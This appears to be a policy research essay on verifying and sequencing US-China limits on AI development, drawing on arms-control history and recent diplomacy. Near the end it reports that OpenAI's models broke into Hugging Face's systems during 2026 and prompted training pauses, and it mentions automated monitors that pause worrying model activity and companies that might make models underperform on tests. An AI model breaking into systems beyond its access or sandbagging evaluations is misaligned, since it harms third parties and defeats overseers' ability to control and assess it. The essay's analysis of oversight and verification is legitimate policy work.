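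Some direct evidence supports the claim that Chinese companies copy a lot. McGuire reports that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude and writes like it, and thezvi describes the model as "somewhat distilled". But copying seems to have limits. McGuire also says that distillation replaces only part of the training process. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the newest frontier systems on cyber tasks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness.

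An American slowdown would therefore probably slow Chinese companies, but 81% seems high. If copying provides between 40% and 60% of their progress, a complete American halt would preserve a six-month lead for about eight or nine months. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely be insufficient, because the second country would catch up and continue. That is compatible with the AI Futures Project's narrower claim that a temporary slowdown would give the United States some breathing room.

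How the United States slowed down would matter too. In Gan's simulation, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 41% if American companies put 5% of their computing power into capability research and 25% into safety. But it is 97% under a monthly ceiling on risk and 87% under a rule that companies may use only older models for research. These two rules reduce the danger from American AI but slow it most when models are very capable, which gives a less careful Chinese project time to catch up. The percentages depend on assumed risks and don't measure the actual danger, but they are a reason for caution about the two rules, which are among the options the AI Futures Project proposed for domestic use.

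The crackdown on distillation could help test whether an American slowdown would hold China back too. It probably would if China falls further behind soon after American companies block copying. If the gap hardly changes, Chinese companies are doing more of their own research than the AI Futures Project assumes. Tighter chip controls began at about the same time, so researchers would need to compare companies that lost access to American models with companies that lost access to chips.

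### When an interim has lasted too long

Governments could set an end date for the interim and review progress every six months by testing whether inspectors can find hidden training runs. Each hidden run should use the smallest cluster that could reach a chosen level of capability at the time, so that the test gets harder as algorithms improve. If inspectors found 10 of 20 hidden runs, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. After 100 attempts, the uncertainty would be about 10 percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish the slow program in the first table from the fast one.

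Developers could measure algorithmic progress by training a model to match one from a year earlier and comparing the compute used. This would narrow the present range of estimates, which is too wide for planning. If efficiency doubles each year, a two-year interim might be tolerable with modest improvements in detection. Governments would need either a much shorter interim or an early limit on research and training if it grows ninefold.

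A trial registry could reduce the uncertainty about hidden chips. If a year of searching didn't narrow the range of estimates for smuggled chips, waiting longer probably wouldn't make a strict training cap enforceable. Officials should also track what share of China's computing power comes from Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates it at about a third, so losing access to foreign chips would be a severe penalty. As the share rises, that penalty weakens, so *C* falls and inspectors need a higher chance of detection.

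Nobody can measure *G* directly, because it depends on what leaders believe a secret lead is worth. Negotiators could calculate the required chance of detection for several plausible values of *G*. They should start the limit as soon as the chance of detection is high enough for most of those values, even if the interim was due to last another year. If two reviews in a row show the required chance rising faster than the actual one, waiting is weakening the agreement, and governments should impose whatever limits inspectors can already check.

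A mild interim limit would provide better information than monitoring alone. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could test verification without enforcing anything, but prefers trying actual limits. Companies and governments have little reason to hide chips from a registry that restricts nothing, so good results from such a trial could be misleading. A modest cap on chip numbers would give them a reason to hide chips, and inspectors would see how they try to do it.

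## What arms control shows about inspecting before limiting

Since 1946, arms-control negotiators have sometimes started with inspections, sometimes with limits, and occasionally with both at once. This history does not show that one order is correct, but it helps explain why a state with nothing to hide might still refuse inspectors.

### The Baruch Plan

On June 14, 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and would license and inspect the rest. In the speech, reproduced as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said that once an adequate control system was "put into effective operation" and penalties for violations existed, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the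 ones it had.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. The Soviet draft convention, hosted by the Marxists Internet Archive, banned atomic weapons and gave their owners three months to destroy them. It provided for no inspections and left punishment to national laws.

Each side proposed the order of inspections and limits that suited it, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would have learned a great deal while giving up little, and it could have abandoned the process with its bombs intact. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union could bargain only with its secrecy about its research and its uranium,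 and that the United States wanted information on both before deciding whether to continue. Inspections could also have revealed targets for American bombers.

The Soviet sequence would have required the United States to destroy its whole arsenal within three months. The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, and nobody would have inspected the crash program Stalin had started in August 1945. The United States was also demobilizing quickly, and according to a US government history published by OSTI, Washington would not give up its atomic deterrent against Soviet forces in Europe without adequate controls.

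The two sides also needed someone to decide when to move from one stage to the next. According to the text in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (Gromyko, 1946), Baruch proposed in December 1946 that the UN commission decide. But the commission backed Baruch's plan that month with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, so Moscow could expect to lose any vote on whether the United States had to disarm. A staged AI agreement would have the same problem if one side's allies could decide when monitoring was good enough for limits to start.

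The Soviet position later moved closer to the American one. The historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin agreed in November 1946 to add international inspection to the Soviet proposals, after Americans criticized them for lacking it. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a control commission with its own inspectors, and in 1948 it suggested that prohibition and control begin at the same time. The two sides still did not agree, which suggests that the order of steps was not the main obstacle. Holloway doubts that Stalin thought a deal was possible or desirable, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had several causes, any of which would have been enough. Many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years. It ended in August 1949, when the United States had more than 100 bombs, up from fewer than 20 in 1947.

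### Limits on nuclear tests

By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. A rough calculation supports this. If there were 100 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random, they would have a 3% chance of visiting the site of a single secret test under the Soviet offer and a 7% chance under the American one. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

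In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Under the treaty, the two countries would exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, which scientists could use to calibrate their instruments. But the exchange would happen only on ratification, and American doubts about verification, which the data might have reduced, helped delay ratification.

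Both governments said they would respect the limit anyway, starting in 1976. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it. Many seismologists disagreed, because the rock under the main Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, which made Soviet explosions look larger than they were.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 let each side measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. One method estimated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the explosive. The two governments then negotiated a new protocol with on-site measurements and inspections. The treaty took effect in December 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

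The limit therefore seems to have held for more than a decade without agreed verification, although the two sides could not settle their disputes about it. A somewhat larger explosion would have given a cheating side little military advantage, so weak monitoring was easier to tolerate. An AI developer that secretly exceeded a training cap might gain much more.

Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires the verification system to be capable of verifying compliance when the treaty enters into force. An international Group of Scientific Experts had spent two decades before the treaty developing and testing verification methods. The system includes about 300 sensor stations, most of which are now operating, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

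The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, China has signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Better sensors did not end the argument about verification, because a state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley notes that opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Science could narrow that disagreement, but politicians still had to decide how much risk to accept.

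### A ban without inspectors

By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but included no routine inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program, much of it inside an organization that posed as civilian. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

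Governments later tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that its inspections were unlikely to catch cheats but could expose biodefense work and trade secrets. Governments also disagreed over export controls, according to Daley.

The technology made agreement harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how the overlap between civilian and military uses affects arms control, and Daley uses it to compare missiles with biology. A missile silo is large, fixed in place and easy to recognize. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain valuable secrets unrelated to weapons.

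The Biological Weapons Convention is a strong warning against relying on an unverified ban, but waiting for verification might not have produced a better one. The problems that blocked the proposed verification protocol in 2001 already existed in the early 1970s, so the likely alternative was no ban at all. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by joining.

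Detecting a violation might not have been enough to stop it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. American officials raised the Sverdlovsk outbreak with Moscow in 1980, but the Soviet biological weapons program continued for more than a decade.

### Inspectors before the treaty

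The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best precedent for building monitoring before setting limits. It began work in 1957, 11 years before governments signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a LessWrong post, describes the agency as much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946. The agency's inspections at first covered only research reactors. When the treaty took effect in 1970 and required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, the agency already had inspectors and methods it could build on.

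Even the early International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had a rule to check. A country that received a reactor or nuclear fuel under the agency's safeguards promised not to use it for military purposes, and accepted inspectors in return for valuable technology. A chip registry with no limits attached would give a government less reason to cooperate, unless registration brought something it wanted, such as access to advanced chips.

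Countries that moved quickly before the treaty also benefited. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The treaty then recognized countries that had tested one before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and all other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. There is no reason to think the agency's early start caused the French or Chinese programs. Still, the cutoff created an incentive to build early, as would an AI cap based on the chips each country holds when limits begin.

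The inspections also had a serious weakness. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the agency's system concentrated on the facilities governments declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. In response, governments strengthened inspections considerably, and the agency can now more easily investigate suspicious sites in countries that accept the additional rules.

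### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states rarely let inspectors go anywhere because inspectors who can see whether a state is building forbidden weapons may also see how to defeat that state. The usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, that states fear secret cheating, is incomplete according to the paper, because a state could prove its honesty by granting such access.

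In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Let *t* be the chance that monitoring detects cheating. A deal is possible only if

*t*(min) ≤ *t* ≤ *t*(max)

The lower bound on inspection is the level of detection needed to deter cheating. The upper bound is the most openness the monitored state can safely allow. Beyond it, the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to break the deal and attack, or to build up its own forces. If the lower bound is above the upper one, no level of inspection works. This is another commitment problem, but here the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns.

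Suppose, for illustration, that a government can detect 20% of violations without help and needs to detect 60%, so inspections must supply the other 40 percentage points. If every 10 points of added detection also raise its chance of winning a war by 3 points, the inspections raise that chance by 12 points. The deal fails if an increase of more than 10 would tempt the government to attack. Better-designed inspections might raise the chance by only 2 points for every 10, or 8 in total, and the deal could work. A device that reveals less can therefore matter as much as one that detects more.

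Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the weapons programs and also protected his life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Governments should therefore be careful about treating a refusal to admit AI inspectors as proof of a secret project.

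Inspections can also expose weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted them partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it did not want other countries to know. The naval powers limited large warships without inspections, because the ships took years to build in the open and spies and newspapers could follow their progress. They did not limit aircraft or armies, because factories and men could switch too easily from civilian to military use.

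A proposed freeze on nuclear weapons failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks succeeded a few years later because satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. Mobile intermediate-range missiles were harder to see. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms.

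The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty gave American inspectors intrusive access to just one Soviet missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments accepted that this arrangement might miss some violations. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military's objections to inspections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country.

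### Inspection with no limit attached

Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that inspections beginning years before a limit would be harder to negotiate, though they do not study this case. In the model, a state with no deal stays closed to monitoring. A deal makes openness worthwhile by saving both sides the cost of an arms race. Before limits take effect, the race continues, so the monitored state risks exposure without that saving.

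Soviet diplomats made a version of this objection for decades. In 1930 they told a disarmament commission that publishing information about weapons could not replace reducing them, and opposed using it to conceal a refusal to disarm. In November 1951, the United States, Britain and France proposed the gradual disclosure and verification of all armed forces and weapons as part of a plan to reduce them. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal and asked for a ban on atomic weapons instead, according to a US chronology held by ICAAD.

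The purest case of inspecting before limiting was Open Skies, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military sites and let each other take photographs from the air. It included no limits on weapons. Khrushchev dismissed it as a way to spy on the Soviet Union. The following year, the United States began taking the photographs without permission, using U-2 spy planes and later satellites.

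The objection was convenient for a secretive country, but it has some merit for AI too. Daley lists what a monitor might learn while checking a data center: how quickly a state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its research. Before a limit takes effect, a rival could use this knowledge at once, because nothing would stop it from training a better model with it. Under a limit, at least some of the knowledge would be harder to exploit. Letting foreign inspectors read a company's messages and code, as supporters of whole-lab inspection want, would therefore be most damaging before limits begin.

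A country with few data centers may have more to fear from monitoring. With South Asia and the Middle East in mind, Weisiger argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that monitoring is harder to combine with security when nuclear forces are small. Similarly, a list of a country's data centers would help a saboteur much more if most of its computing power were at ten sites than if it were spread over a thousand. China has much less computing power than the United States, so it could reasonably ask for more protection.

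Daley nevertheless thinks monitoring without a cap could be worthwhile if both governments valued early warning of what the other was doing. Each would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check the declarations, but could keep training. This would reduce the chance of a surprise and of a panicked response to one. It makes most sense if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that was ahead and did expect this would lose part of its advantage by giving warning, so it would have little reason to take part.

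The objection that inspections enable spying is much weaker against experiments than against permanent inspections. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each observed one explosion at the other's test site, using agreed equipment, and gained little that would help in a war. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test monitoring devices on a cluster built for the purpose, running a model that anyone can download. They would learn how well the devices worked without entering an operating laboratory. Once governments wanted continuous access to real data centers, spying would again be a serious concern, and they would probably need to offer something in exchange, most obviously a modest limit on both sides.

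Coe and Vaynman's argument favors starting with a modest limit for another reason. They note that inspectors can watch a country allowed 100 nuclear weapons less closely than one allowed none, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. By the same logic, a high cap on training would need less intrusive monitoring than a ban. But very strict rules can also make checking easier if they remove the civilian activity that hides cheating. The great powers could have made limits on mechanized armies easier to verify by banning all motor vehicles, but at an enormous cost to their economies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan to switch off every chip that inspectors cannot verify would similarly give up civilian computing to make verification easier.

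### How AI researchers use the argument

Most researchers who study AI verification accept that inspections expose secrets, but they disagree about how much technology can help. Harack and colleagues call the tradeoff between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. This closely follows Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, since inspections are most dangerous when other secrets are kept in the same place.

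Baker is more optimistic. He argues that revealing the locations of data centers should be manageable, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. The comparison with nuclear bases is weakened by the fact that each superpower also had missiles on submarines that the other could not find, so it could retaliate even if it lost every base it had disclosed. A country that lost its largest data centers to sabotage would have no comparable reserve of computing power.

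Baker also found that the strongest verification systems for missile limits, test bans and nonproliferation have no known major failures, and that each followed a weaker system. For example, American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before they checked the more important long-range ones. This is good evidence for starting with imperfect verification but weaker evidence for starting without limits, because the missile and nonproliferation systems were already checking real restrictions while they were being improved. The strong record is also based on only a few known attempts to cheat.

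*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviews nuclear, chemical and biological agreements as well as export controls. It concludes that AI agreements will need robust verification and suggests that this may require inspectors to see code and data centers. Coe and Vaynman would expect governments to resist that kind of access.

Daley worries that better technology could make the problem worse. An AI system that can detect a forbidden training run in monitoring data may also infer a laboratory's schedule or a country's reserves of computing power from it. A government must also consider what future systems could extract from stored records. If it responds by sharing less, its rival becomes less certain that it is complying and asks for more access, which makes the government more afraid of revealing secrets.

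Daley's remedy is monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from all other information and lets the inspected country check what leaves the building. The INF factory sensor did this for missiles. For AI, researchers have shown ways to reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system could withstand a hostile government. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral monitor, though Iraq's experience shows why a state might fear that its enemy had infiltrated the monitor.

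### What so few cases can show

The table compares the main cases by order and by whether a rival could detect violations from outside.

| Case | What came first | Could rivals see violations from outside? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interwar naval treaties | Limits | Mostly | Held back large warships until the mid-1930s |
| Baruch Plan and Soviet reply | The sides never agreed | No | No agreement |
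| SALT I | Satellites | Mostly | Limits on missiles |
| Threshold Test Ban | Limit | Partly | Both sides apparently complied; in force after 16 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Ban | No | Large secret Soviet program |
| IAEA and Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspectors | Partly | Few new nuclear states; Iraq came close |
| INF Treaty | Both together | No | Both sides destroyed their missiles |
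| Comprehensive test ban | Monitoring methods | Mostly | Never took effect |

Whether limits or monitoring came first is a poor guide to how arms control agreements turned out. Limits came first in the naval treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention, while monitoring came first in SALT I and the comprehensive test ban. How easily outsiders could detect cheating explains the results better, although the INF Treaty shows that well-designed inspections can compensate when cheating is hard to see from outside.

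Eight cases, most of them dominated by the same two countries, are too few to separate these causes. The INF Treaty, the Joint Verification Experiment and the 1990 protocol also came within about three years of each other, during Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Better relations may have made both inspections and limits possible. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case whose outcome one large shock might have changed, so they study how officials reasoned instead of drawing lessons from the outcome alone.

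AI also differs from weapons in a way that affects the order of inspection and limits. A 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974, but a fixed cap on training compute becomes looser as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the effective training compute allowed under a cap would grow about 43 million-fold over the 16 years the test ban took to enter into force. That trend is unlikely to last so long, but an AI treaty delayed as long as the test ban would still need a new limit.

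Fast detection also matters more for AI. If inspectors take a week to discover an illegal nuclear test, they have still caught it before the tester can build many weapons, but a week after an illegal training run ends, the developer may have already copied the model. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons become less useful once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas AI has no obvious level at which more capability stops being valuable. A secret lead could therefore tempt a government for much longer.

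The closest historical precedent depends on what an AI agreement limits. A very large data center resembles a battleship because it is slow to build and hard to hide. Governments could cap the number or size of such sites early and rely mostly on satellites and other intelligence. The computing done inside is more like the work done in a fermenter, because permitted and forbidden uses can look the same from outside. A limit on that computing without inspections would risk being violated in secret, as the Biological Weapons Convention was. Inspections without a limit would invite Khrushchev's objection to Open Skies, that it was a form of spying.

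## Whether limits would follow once monitoring works

A government that admits inspectors before any limits exist takes the risk that limits will never follow. An agreement can reduce this risk by stating in advance what will trigger them. Neither "Pacing the Frontier" nor the early stages of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty specifies such a trigger.

Negotiators could have the limits begin on a fixed date, when the monitoring passes a technical test, or when AI reaches a measured level of capability. The limits could also begin by default unless the parties vote to delay them. Or the parties could build the monitoring first and negotiate the limits afterwards.

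### Dates, tests and votes

The simplest way to tie limits to monitoring is to set a fixed date for the limits to begin, since nobody has to agree a second time. But as the date approaches, whichever government has been slower to build its share of the monitoring can argue that it would be reckless to enforce a rule nobody can check. Its rival must then accept an extension or limit itself alone. Washington and Beijing are used to moving deadlines. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), their tariff truce was due to end on November 10, 2026, but Wu reports that the two leaders agreed in September to extend it by two months. That extension kept an existing restraint in place, whereas extending the period before AI limits begin would delay a new one.

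With a technical test, limits begin only once the monitoring has been shown to work, for example when inspectors find at least nine of ten training runs that a test team has hidden. No state would have to obey a rule before anyone could check its rival's compliance. But the country under inspection can influence the result. If inspectors would find 95% of hidden runs in a cooperative country, they would pass the test 91% of the time. Officials in a less cooperative country could issue visas slowly, install unusual cables and file chip records late, and any of these could be an honest mistake. If the detection rate fell to 80% as a result, inspectors would pass only 38% of the time.

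If limits begin only after monitoring passes a test, a country that is behind in AI could gain by obstructing the test. Suppose it is six months behind the leader, catches up by four months in each year of unrestricted training, and expects the limit to freeze the gap. It stays six months behind if inspectors pass the first annual test, but will be only two months behind at the next one if they fail. Mild obstruction raises the chance of failure from 9% to 62%, which narrows the gap by about two months on average, and officials can blame the equipment.

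The leader can also stall the test by telling its own inspectors not to look very hard if it expects to extend its lead during the interim. Neutral testers would help prevent this. To deter obstruction, the agreement could make a country switch off any site where inspectors missed a hidden run until inspectors pass a repeat test there. A laggard would then lose computing power by failing, but so would an honest country with faulty equipment, so the shutdowns should probably be brief.

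A capability trigger would start the limits when a model can do a specified task, such as completing an AI research project without human help. Governments would give up nothing until the danger was close. But the leading country's models would probably reach the trigger first, so that country has the most reason to avoid testing. Its companies could withhold their strongest models from testers or make them underperform on the tests, and its government could pressure the testers.

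Asia Society describes American arrangements that would make this easy. CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it tests them only under voluntary agreements. A June 2026 executive order encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The benchmark that decides which models qualify is classified, so China could not check a trigger based on it. Also in June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented the order.

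If limits take effect only once AI reaches a certain capability, a country that is behind could stall them by never agreeing on what to measure. Before the September talks between the US and China, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two governments to try to settle only basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

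Even an accurate measurement could come too late. By Anthropic's figures, the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles about every four months. If tests took place every three months and companies had another three to comply, models could be handling tasks nearly three times as long as the trigger by the time the limit applied. Negotiators would need to set the trigger well below the level they feared, and to require tests of the models that companies use internally as well as those they release.

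When limits apply by default, the voting rule determines who can delay them. If either country can order a delay, each has a veto over the limits. If both must agree to a delay, either government can insist that the limits begin. Suppose each government has a 60% chance of wanting a delay when the time comes, and their views are independent. A new negotiation would produce limits only if both governments wanted them, and the chance of that is 16%. With the same preferences, the chance that limits begin rises to 64% if they apply by default and both governments must agree to postpone them.

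That advantage is smaller in practice because a government that expects to lose such a vote may refuse to sign or withdraw. Two governments under pressure from their AI companies could also keep voting together for delay, so the agreement would need to cap the number and length of postponements. And a government that planned to cheat would vote for limits to begin early, before inspectors could catch it.

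Leaving the limits to a later negotiation is the easiest option to sign, but also the easiest to stall, since either side only has to withhold its agreement. A side that has extended its lead in the meantime will have less reason to agree. Legislatures can stall too, as the US Senate did with the comprehensive nuclear test ban. But waiting lets negotiators base the limit on what they have learned from monitoring, whereas a compute threshold chosen years earlier might be badly out of date.

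A combination could keep that advantage without letting either side block all limits. The parties could agree now on a modest limit that inspectors can already check, such as a cap on chips at large declared sites, and have it take effect on a set date unless both vote to postpone it. They could then negotiate a better limit to replace it. If a government stalled those talks, the cap would still apply.

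### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had not agreed to any verification or limits on AI development. Their talks had dealt with warnings, exchanges of views and one principle about military use.

On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. US trade representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. American negotiators therefore set aside the most obvious concession they could have offered in exchange for inspections or limits.

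Within a week, the US and Chinese governments had agreed to create an incident channel and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. Nearly two months later, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two official texts, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one calls it AI.

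China's commerce ministry said the first US-China dialogue on AI took place within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society had argued in July that where each government placed the dialogue would show how it understood the problem. It considered the State Department's arms-control bureau the natural place for any arms-control part of the dialogue, and noted that the Treasury does not usually play a major role in AI. Trade officials have experience negotiating deals, but they are an odd choice if either government expects to negotiate inspections soon.

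In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing test methods could eventually help with limits triggered by a model's capabilities, because both governments would need to trust the same measurements. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

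Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

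The military principle is the closest the two governments have come to a limit. It concerns how armed forces use AI rather than how companies develop it, and it would be very hard to verify, since counting every chip in a country would not show whether a person had approved a strike. It is also a fairly small step beyond 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The principle now covers more kinds of military action, but neither government has proposed a way to verify it.

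American officials do not want the talks to lead to shared limits. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China says it is willing to continue the dialogue but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

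American and Chinese officials held a first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it lapsed after the US administration changed. Asia Society blames its staffing by generalist diplomats and security officials, who lacked the technical capacity and authority to deal with frontier models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the American team as technical experts who faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The two accounts disagree about the Americans, but in both, the talks lacked suitable counterparts. The 2026 dialogue has more support from both leaders but, so far, little more formal structure.

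### What companies promised and what they did

AI companies have a longer record of commitments than the two governments do. In its 2023 safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to make them safe. In February 2026, it removed its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

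The promise lasted about two and a half years, roughly as long as some proposals expect the interim to last. Anthropic openly dropped it when keeping it could have meant falling behind competitors. This is evidence against relying on a company's promise to accept limits later, but it also supports Anthropic's argument that such promises need to bind competitors. In June, the company proposed to slow down if others verifiably did the same. That replaced an unconditional promise with a conditional one, and nobody can yet meet the condition.

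That summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training anyway. OpenAI stopped for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the employees' statement. The incidents explain the pauses at least as well. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had a commercial reason to look careful.

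The pauses required much less of the companies than a treaty would. Two weeks is about a thirteenth of a six-month lead, and neither company stopped all its training. Each also decided for itself when to stop and resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

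OpenAI did adopt one rule that could last after the embarrassment fades. Its new monitoring tools are meant to alert safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and to pause the activity automatically if the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time. This is a small example of a default limit, although OpenAI can change it at any time. Both companies also brought in outside reviewers. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible.

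### Do early steps lead to limits or replace them?

Supporters of early steps believe such steps build the trust and institutions that limits will need. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring AI incidents would be an important starting point, even if the talks achieved little else. To run one, governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, appoint people to respond, and find experts who can judge whether a report is true, all of which an inspection system would also require. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told Wu that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last. On this view, the companies' pauses also helped by showing that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks and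 survive.

Early steps may instead relieve the pressure for limits. Leaders can announce a dialogue and take credit for acting on AI safety without restricting anyone, and companies can endorse future verification tools while they keep training. Bessent's remarks give this reading some support. In May, he said he did not think the United States would be discussing AI with China if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. After the Shenzhen meeting, he described the American lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A government that talks because it is ahead has little reason to let the talks limit its lead. Anthropic's record also fits this reading, since it dropped its own pause commitment four months before calling for a shared one.

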